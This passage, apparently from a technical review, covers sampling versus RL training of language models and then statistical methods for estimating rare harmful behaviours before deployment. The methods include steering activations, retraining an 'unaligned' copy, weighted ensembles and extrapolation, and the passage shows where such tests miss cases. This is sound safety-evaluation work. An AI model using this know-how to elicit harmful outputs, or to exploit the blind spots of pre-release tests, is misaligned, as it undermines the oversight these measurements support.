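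min(C_∞, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2)).

C_∞ is the worst-case coverage of the optimal policy, which also determines how many samples exact rejection sampling needs. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the other two terms are each about 22,000. The bound holds even if the algorithm can draw from every policy π_θ as well as from the base model. In the proof, the algorithm must find one hidden response to reach a high reward. It can do this by drawing about C_∞ responses from the base model, or by guessing a θ that points almost exactly toward the hidden response. The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Until the algorithm finds the response, it has no information about how to change the policy.

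Their algorithm SpannerSampling matches this dependence on coverage. It works in two phases.

1. Draw pairs of responses from the base model, and request their rewards only if the difference between their features is unlike those of earlier pairs. The selected pairs form the "spanner".
2. Estimate the reward from the data, use rejection sampling to draw a response from the base model tilted by this estimate, request its reward, and repeat. For feature differences that the spanner does not cover well, set the estimated reward difference to zero.

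The number of draws grows as C_∞ times a polynomial in the other quantities, but the number of rewards requested does not depend on C_∞. In contrast, training repeatedly on the current policy's own responses can require about min(C_∞, exp(1/β)) rewards, because it may not produce a good response until one appears by chance.

SpannerSampling reduces the number of rewards needed, but not the amount of sampling needed to generate a response afterward. It outputs a rejection sampler on top of the base model, so each new response still takes up to about C_∞ draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only by drawing from the trained policies π_θ can be efficient in both rewards and computing time on every problem of this kind.

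A second algorithm explores one token or step at a time. It replaces C_∞ with the largest density ratio for a single step, which can be 2 when C_∞ is 2^H for a response of H steps. The algorithm requires the optimal policy's next-step probabilities to have the same simple form in known features at every position. This condition in effect lets the algorithm learn the value function from a modest number of examples, but a simple reward for whole responses does not guarantee that it holds. Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept because its dependence on the other quantities is much worse than SpannerSampling's.

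### Does training reach solutions that sampling cannot?

In practice, researchers debate this question in terms of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RL-trained versions and found that the base models caught up at large k. Zhang and colleagues summarize this position as the view that current RLVR mostly makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base model can already produce. *ProRL*, published the same year by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged training does expand what models can solve.

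The base models may catch up because training narrows the range of responses. *AGPO* (2026) explains that raising the probability of known correct solutions lowers that of all others, including correct ones that the model has not yet tried. The usual KL penalty does little to prevent this. If a trained model gives only one in a hundred of the base model's equally likely correct solutions, that narrowing adds just 4.6 nats of KL divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that pass@k fell in models trained with the usual penalty or with none. It proposes penalizing the base model's divergence from the trained model instead, which becomes very large when the trained model stops producing responses that the base model often gives.

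Zhang and colleagues recently drew 512 samples per AIME problem from the base and trained models and 256 from their hybrid.

| Share of problems solved | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
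| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 28.3% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2% | 40.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 64.2% | 72.5% |

For both models, the advantage of RL disappears by 256 draws. Comparing equal numbers of draws also favors RL, because the trained 4B model's responses average about 6,500 tokens and the base model's about 3,200. With about the same number of tokens, 64 draws from the trained model solve 51.9% of problems and 128 draws from the base model solve 52.5%.

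The hybrid's results show that some of what the trained model learned is useful beyond its own responses. For the 4B model at k = 256, the hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. The hybrid runs both models at every token, so it needs more computation for the same number of draws. Because the hybrid mixes two models, Zhang and colleagues do not claim that RL created new solutions.

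The base model does not catch up on every task. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a scheduling problem and checked for the exact sequence of activities, not just the final answer. At k = 256, the trained model succeeded on about 64% of problems and the base model on 14%. But on a second task, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, two RL-trained versions stayed weak by the same standard and had a lower pass@k than the base model.

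Checking only final answers can overstate how many problems a base model solves at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The comparison is loose because a model's wrong answers are not uniformly random, but a high pass@256 is still weak evidence that the model reached its correct answers by real reasoning.

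The dispute partly depends on what "reach" means. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, a language model gives every possible response some probability, so its pass@k approaches 100% for every problem as k grows. In that sense, training never adds a solution. But if training raises a problem's success rate from one in a billion to one in ten, the expected number of draws needed to solve it falls from about a billion to ten, and whether the solution was "already there" has no practical importance. The pass@k figures show that RL on these small models mostly raised success rates on problems the base model could already solve within a few hundred draws. They are little evidence about larger or longer training runs, where ProRL's argument would apply.

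### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RL mostly concentrates probability on responses that are already likely under the base model, a different way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same result without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample from the base model's response probabilities raised to a power α and renormalized. This is a tilted distribution with 1/β = α − 1 whose reward is the response's log-probability under the base model, so the method needs no checker or reward model.

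Sharpening complete responses differs from lowering the temperature at each token. Suppose the base model starts with A 60% of the time and then picks one of ten equally likely continuations. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B and always continues the same way. With α = 4, sharpening each token separately raises the probability of starting with A from 60% to 84%. Sharpening complete responses lowers it to 0.5%, because each response starting with A has a base probability of only 6%.

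The method uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to revise a response repeatedly. Each time, it picks a position, keeps the text before it, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that makes the samples converge to the target distribution. Karan and Du conclude that the method matches and sometimes exceeds RL's single-answer accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce a gain of that size. They used the original settings, with α = 4 and 10 revisions for each of 16 blocks, and a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for RL. Across three models, it recovered 18% to 27% of RL's gain. On AIME, it did not consistently improve results, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Responses that ended in repetition also became about twice as common, perhaps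 because a model gives repeated text a high probability.

The conflicting results may reflect differences in the base models, the RL runs used for comparison and the length limits. Later methods use the revisions more selectively. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) restarts from positions where the model is most uncertain about the next token. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also skips revisions in blocks where the model is confident.

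### Sampling compared with preference training

With a learned reward model, the same kind of sampler can target the ordinary tilted distribution. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, do this with a method called QAlign. It cuts the current response at a random position, lets the base model write a new ending, and accepts the new response with probability

min(1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/β) · length(old)/length(new)).

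The base model's probabilities cancel, so the method works even with access only to the model's text output. Each attempt builds on part of an accepted response, so the limit for choosing among n base-model draws does not apply.

Faria and Smith applied QAlign to an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had been fine-tuned on example responses. They compared the results with those of a version trained further with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs. Both methods generated 1,024 responses per question. QAlign chose the most common answer among its accepted responses, and the DPO model used a majority vote. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, where responses rarely match exactly, both chose the response most similar to the others.

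| Benchmark | QAlign | DPO with majority vote | Best-of-1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 58.0% | 55.8% | 31.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.5% | 45.4% | 45.3% |
| MMLU-Redux | 62.5% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| IFEval | 75.4% | 76.2% | 59.3% |
| Average | 67.1% | 65.6% | 53.5% |

QAlign has the higher average, mostly because of TruthfulQA, while the DPO model is slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks. Best-of-n does much worse, which fits the earlier finding that it can overoptimize an imperfect reward model. QAlign keeps β fixed, so more computation brings it closer to the same target instead of continually raising the reward.

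The comparison leaves out the computation used for DPO training, about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Ignoring the reward model, a model of this size could generate about 2.2 million 500-token responses with the same computation, or 1,024 responses to each of about 2,100 questions. Sampling could therefore take less computation overall for a few hundred difficult questions. A service that answers millions of questions would use far less computation by training once and drawing a single response to each, if one response from the trained model is accurate enough.

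## How many draws it takes to see a rare behavior

Finding an unwanted behavior that occurs once in a million responses takes as many draws as finding an equally rare correct answer. A test before release may cover thousands of responses, while a popular service produces billions a day, so a behavior that never appears in testing can still appear thousands of times after release.

### Seeing, estimating and ruling out

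If each draw independently shows the behavior with probability p, it takes 1/p draws on average to see it once. For small p, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3/p draws. This is because the chance that all n draws miss the behavior is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3.

Measuring p takes longer. The number of sightings in n draws has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so its standard deviation is about 1/√(np) of its mean. A relative error of e therefore takes

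n ≈ 1/(p · e²)

draws, which means about 100 sightings for an error of 10%.

| p | log(1/p) (nats) | Average wait for a sighting | 95% chance of a sighting | Estimate with 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

As with any hard constraint, log(1/p) is the KL divergence from the base model to its own responses that show the behavior. It is also the log of the average number of draws needed to see the behavior once. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3 times as many draws (1.1 nats more), and an estimate with 10% error takes about 100 times as many (4.6 nats more). Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point to the 100 billion draws needed at p = 10⁻⁹ as the reason plain sampling can't supply reference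 values for such rare events. At 1,000 responses per second, those draws would take about three years.

An order-of-magnitude estimate of a behavior's probability p is often enough. Getting within a factor of ten of p in 95% of runs takes about 3/p draws. Seeing the behavior at least once in 95% of runs takes the same number, because the estimate fails mainly when the behavior never appears and p is estimated as zero.

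If the behavior does not appear in n draws, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on p, since at any higher rate it would have appeared at least 95% of the time. The behavior is then at least log(n/3) nats from the base model. For 10,000 draws, these limits are 0.03% for p and 8.1 nats for the distance. If the behavior appears once in n draws, the 95% confidence interval for p is still wide, from 0.025/n to 5.6/n.

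Showing that a service with N requests should expect less than one failure therefore takes about 3N draws with no failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. Showing this for one day at that volume would take more than 7.5 billion draws with no failures. The 3/n limit also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the check for the behavior never misses a case. If the check catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n.

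### Why many prompts together follow a power law

For a single prompt, the chance of no success in k draws falls exponentially, as e^(−pk). For a set of prompts with different values of p, the average of these curves can fall much more slowly. A convenient model is the Beta distribution, which gives p a density proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1). Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^k gives the same form with b + k in place of b. The average chance of no success is therefore a ratio of two normalizing constants:

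E[(1 − p)^k] = Γ(a+b) · Γ(b+k) / (Γ(b) · Γ(a+b+k)) ≈ (Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)) · k^(−a).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The result is a power law whose exponent a depends only on how many prompts have p close to zero. After k draws, almost every prompt with p well above 1/k has succeeded. The remaining prompts mostly have p below about 1/k, and their share is proportional to k^(−a).

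The Codex results show how slowly the share of solved problems can grow with more draws. A Beta distribution with a = 0.19 and b = 0.48 reproduces both of its success rates, 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Under this distribution, each tenfold increase in draws reduces the unsolved share by only about 36%, and solving 90% of the problems would take about 28,000 draws per problem. These estimates are only illustrative because the distribution was fitted to just two numbers.

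Brown and colleagues reported in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. The negative logarithm of that share often followed a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) traced the power law to the many problems with success rates near zero. In their account, the curve eventually falls exponentially if no problem has a success rate below some minimum, and it levels off if some problems are impossible. They found that estimating the distribution of success rates first, instead of fitting the curve directly, predicts the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the relative error.

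The power law applies only to repeated draws on the same prompts. If every draw uses a new random prompt, each draw shows the behavior with the average probability E[p], and the chance of not seeing it in n draws is (1 − E[p])^n, which falls exponentially with n. A test that repeats a fixed set of prompts therefore follows a different curve from a service that receives new ones.

Unwanted behavior is also much more likely to appear at least once under repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without using jailbreaks. The table shows, for four of these models, the share of requests that received at least one harmful response.

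| Model | Single most likely response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend on an automated judge, and small error rates matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests. The differences between the models suggest that the judge's error rate was lower than that on Olmo's responses, but the right-hand column is still less certain than the number of draws implies.

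### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

When a few prompts cause most of the risk, the highest p across prompts matters more than the average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this maximum for far more prompts than they tested.

1. Measure p for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach each score.
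4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in n would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the share of cases above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. The highest score then grows linearly with log n, so log(1/p) for the riskiest prompt shrinks as a power of n. If log(1/p) is 20 nats for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 14 for the riskiest of 1,000, it should be 9.8 for the riskiest of 10,000 and 6.9 for the riskiest of 100,000. The highest p would then have risen from about two in a billion to one in a thousand.

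In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues took p to be the probability of one specified harmful sentence. Computing this takes a single pass through the model and no sampling, but the measurement leaves out every other wording. They generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 hazardous substances, and used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models, each with and without post-training.

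Of all the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the method used 900 requests to make a forecast for 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

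The advantage over the baseline was larger for a second quantity, the share of prompts whose p exceeds a level that no test prompt reached. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. In a smaller experiment that measured p by sampling 100 to 500 responses per request, the error in the highest p was 0.17 orders of magnitude. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

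The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one request in 50,000 is an unusual kind that succeeds half the time. A test with 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores carry no information about them. Among 100,000 later requests, there is an 86% chance that at least one is of this kind. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, describes testing a few thousand queries to forecast the risk for millions. The ratio is similar to those in the experiments, but the largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries.

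### Drawing from an altered model

Importance sampling can estimate p for a single prompt with far fewer draws, by drawing from a proposal q that shows the behavior more often. The estimate weights each sighting by the ratio of its probabilities:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ h(y_i) · π_ref(y_i)/q(y_i),

where h is 1 for a response that shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The average of p̂ over many runs is exactly p, as long as q can produce every response with the behavior that the base model can. From a decomposition of the variance by Yang and colleagues, the number of draws for a relative error of e is

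n = ((1 + χ²)/r − 1) / e².

Here r is the probability that a draw from the proposal shows the behavior. Considering only responses that show the behavior, χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the base model's distribution from the proposal's. It is zero if the different forms of the behavior occur in the same proportions under both. With r = 50% and χ² = 4, reaching an error of 10% takes 900 draws, however small p is.

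Angell and colleagues obtain the proposal by steering the model, which means shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful responses. They tune the steering strength and mix in the base model's next-token probabilities to keep the proposal close to the base model. In their tests, this method matched the estimates from 10,000 plain draws while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. For sycophancy and invented facts, it needed about 5% of the usual number of samples.

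These tests can't confirm very low estimates, because the reference values come from ten thousand plain draws, which can't measure a rate much below 10⁻⁴. The comparison also excluded requests for which the behavior never appeared in those draws. Some of the estimates are far lower than 10⁻⁴. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by plain sampling. An ordinary rewording of the same request raised the estimate to 0.0015, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be of little use in predicting the rate for another.

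Yang and colleagues go further and retrain a copy of the model as the proposal. Their method, iterative unalignment, needs no examples of the behavior. It trains the copy to raise a surrogate, a quantity that the model can compute and that tends to rise with the behavior. A KL penalty keeps the copy close to the base model, and the method strengthens this penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

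The method was tested mainly on a simple event, the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the text. Adding up the token's probabilities along ordinary responses gives precise reference values for this event, even if the token never appears. On GPT-2 Small with 50-token texts, events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ took about 1,100 draws to estimate within a factor of ten in 95% of runs. Plain sampling needs about 92 million draws. Training the copy takes another 38,400 responses per event, but even including this training, the method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling.

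For more common events, the training takes more computation than it saves. For three words in a given order, with probability 0.0026, the method used about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. The surrogate was also unusually good in these tests because it was the log-probability of the target token itself. Behavior such as deleting important data has no comparable measure, and Yang and colleagues note that estimates are unreliable when the surrogate misses some forms of the event.

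Sampling from an altered model can miss most of a behavior without any warning. Suppose the behavior takes two forms, with base probabilities of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, and the altered model produces the rarer form half the time and the more common form only once in 100 million draws. A run of 1,000 draws then almost always returns an estimate near 10⁻⁷, with an apparent error of about 3%, although the true rate is about a hundred times higher. About one run in 100,000 includes the more common form, which has an importance weight of 1,000, and returns an estimate of about 1. These rare overestimates bring the average over all runs up to the true rate.

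Mixing in the base model at every token ensures that the proposal can produce any response the base model can, but this guarantee weakens as responses get longer. With an even mixture, the ratio of base to proposal probability can still reach 2¹⁰⁰ for a 100-token response.

### Splitting the search into stages

Weighted ensembles need no proposal because they keep drawing from the base model. Liu and colleagues maintain a fixed number of partial responses, whose weights sum to 1. At regular checkpoints they sort the partial responses into groups and resample each group to about the same size, copying members in proportion to their weights. The copies share their group's total weight equally. A small group that looks promising thus gets many continuations, each with a small weight. The estimate of p is the total weight of the final responses that show the behavior, and it is correct on average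 for any grouping, even a random one.

The grouping determines how much the estimate varies from run to run. Liu and colleagues group early text by the model's internal activations and later text by a scorer for the behavior. On one story prompt, the behavior appeared 13 times in about a million plain draws, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With a budget of 14,336 samples, plain sampling would miss the behavior in 84% of runs, while the best weighted ensemble gave an estimate of zero in only 3%. The ensemble's estimates still had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself, making them only about as precise as plain sampling with twice as many draws.

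Thirteen sightings also leave the reference value uncertain by about 28%, so the errors that Liu and colleagues report for the main methods, mostly between 1% and 35%, are too close together to rank the methods. When Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt, the standard deviation was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling at the same budget. The 10- to 20-fold saving evidently does not carry over to every model and behavior.

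Stages can also be defined by the severity of the behavior. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study how often random 40-token prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive responses. They test 1,000 prompts, keep the 10% with the most severe responses, and make small random changes to these to generate 900 new prompts whose responses are at least as severe. They repeat this until enough responses reach the target severity, then estimate p by multiplying the shares that passed each stage.

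Each stage covers a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, so the number of tests grows in proportion to log(1/p) instead of 1/p. Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 tests to estimate that 0.023% of prompts led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce responses longer than 6,000 tokens. The same number of independent prompts would produce fewer than one such response on average. If the stages kept working at lower probabilities, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ would take about 8,200 tests.

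That condition is demanding because the behavior must have degrees, and small changes to moderately severe cases must lead to the most severe ones. Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling in four settings, and the two agreed well, but they don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. Their estimates also apply only to the artificial prompts, and generating those prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of a hundred.

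In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a series of tilted distributions as the stages. Their sampler repeatedly rewrites the end of a response, as QAlign does, and they combine the results from all the tilts into one estimate. They estimated how often a story-writing model with 8 million parameters writes text that is very hard to read. Using about as many tokens as a plain sample of 4.2 million responses, they reached levels of difficulty that never appeared in that sample. In the extreme tail, doubling the number of steps still changed some estimates by almost 100%.

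A graded measure such as readability guides the sampler toward rare cases. Yang and colleagues applied the same sampler to their token events and observed none with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. Small rewrites rarely reach a response that has little in common with its neighbors.

### Extrapolating between two models

Instead of searching for rare cases, a tester can measure a behavior where it is common and extrapolate. This requires a variant of the model with weaker safety training. Multiplying the two models' next-token probabilities, each raised to a power, and renormalizing gives a series of intermediate models:

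π_α(next token) ∝ π_ref(next token)^α · π_variant(next token)^(1−α).

At α = 0 this is the variant, and at α = 1 it is the model under test. For a choice between two tokens, the log-odds are exactly linear in α, and when p is small they are almost equal to log p. For longer responses, log p is often close to linear in α, but this is not guaranteed. The tester estimates p at several values of α where the behavior is still frequent, fits a line to log p, and extends it to α = 1.

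On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, this extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer draws. The task was to identify which harmful requests that had produced no harmful response in 100 draws would produce one within 100,000. This is easier than estimating p, because it depends only on how the requests rank.

Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation can be biased, and more draws do not remove the bias. Suppose again that a behavior takes two forms. The first has probability 10⁻⁶ in the tested model and 0.9 in the variant, while the second has probability 10⁻⁵ in the tested model and 10⁻⁷ in the variant. In a two-step approximation with one choice per response, the second form becomes more common than the first only at α = 0.87, where each is rarer than one in 100,000. The fitted line therefore follows the first form and underestimates p by a factor of about 11.

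*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* examined another kind of extrapolation in 2024, using random inputs and a model that always picks its most likely next token. The researchers fitted a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extended it into the tail. Importance sampling tended to be more accurate than extrapolation for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and a budget of about 65,000 model calls. The researchers remain interested in extrapolation because it can give a useful estimate even when a search finds no example.

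*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a sampler that works in stages, moving through possible activations instead of texts. This reduces the number of estimates that come out as zero. But the sampler relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so any error in the fit remains in the estimate.

### Comparing the estimates

The table lists four methods for a fixed prompt, with the approximate lowest probability for which a test had a nonzero reference value.

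| Method | Source of the draws | Lowest probability checked | Reported saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Altered model | 10⁻⁴ | 10–20 times fewer draws |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Retrained copy | 10⁻⁹ | About 950–1,750 times less computation at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Base model | 10⁻⁵ | About 2 times fewer draws at best on the main prompt |
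| Extrapolation between models | Mixtures of two models | 10⁻⁵ | Up to 30 times fewer draws |

The savings are not directly comparable, because the tests used different behaviors and different measures of error. The measure matters more than usual when estimates can be zero. For example, an estimator that always returns zero has a lower squared relative error than plain sampling with 0.1/p draws. Its error is 1, while plain sampling averages 10, because the behavior appears in about one run in ten and those runs overestimate p tenfold.

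Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude, treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong, and report the error that 95% of runs stay within. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. In their experiments, their method often did best when both kinds of error counted equally, but another method that tends to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized more. Penalizing underestimates more suits a check for catastrophic failures.

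Changing the definition of the behavior after sampling can also make an estimate too low. Liu and colleagues reused their old samples after lowering the threshold for toxic text, which made the event about seven times as common. The two proposal-based methods underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because their samples concentrated on the original event. The weighted ensembles were off by 1% to 14%.

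The rate p is at least the sum of the base model's probabilities for the distinct responses found to show the behavior, whichever method found them. For long responses, this lower limit is usually far too low to be useful. Setting an upper limit without assuming anything about the form of the behavior requires plain draws from the base model. If a tenth of n draws are plain and none of these shows the behavior, p is below about 30/n with 95% confidence. For the behavior with two forms and a run of 1,000 draws, this upper limit is 3%, while the importance sampling estimate is 10⁻⁷ and the true rate is about 10⁻⁵.
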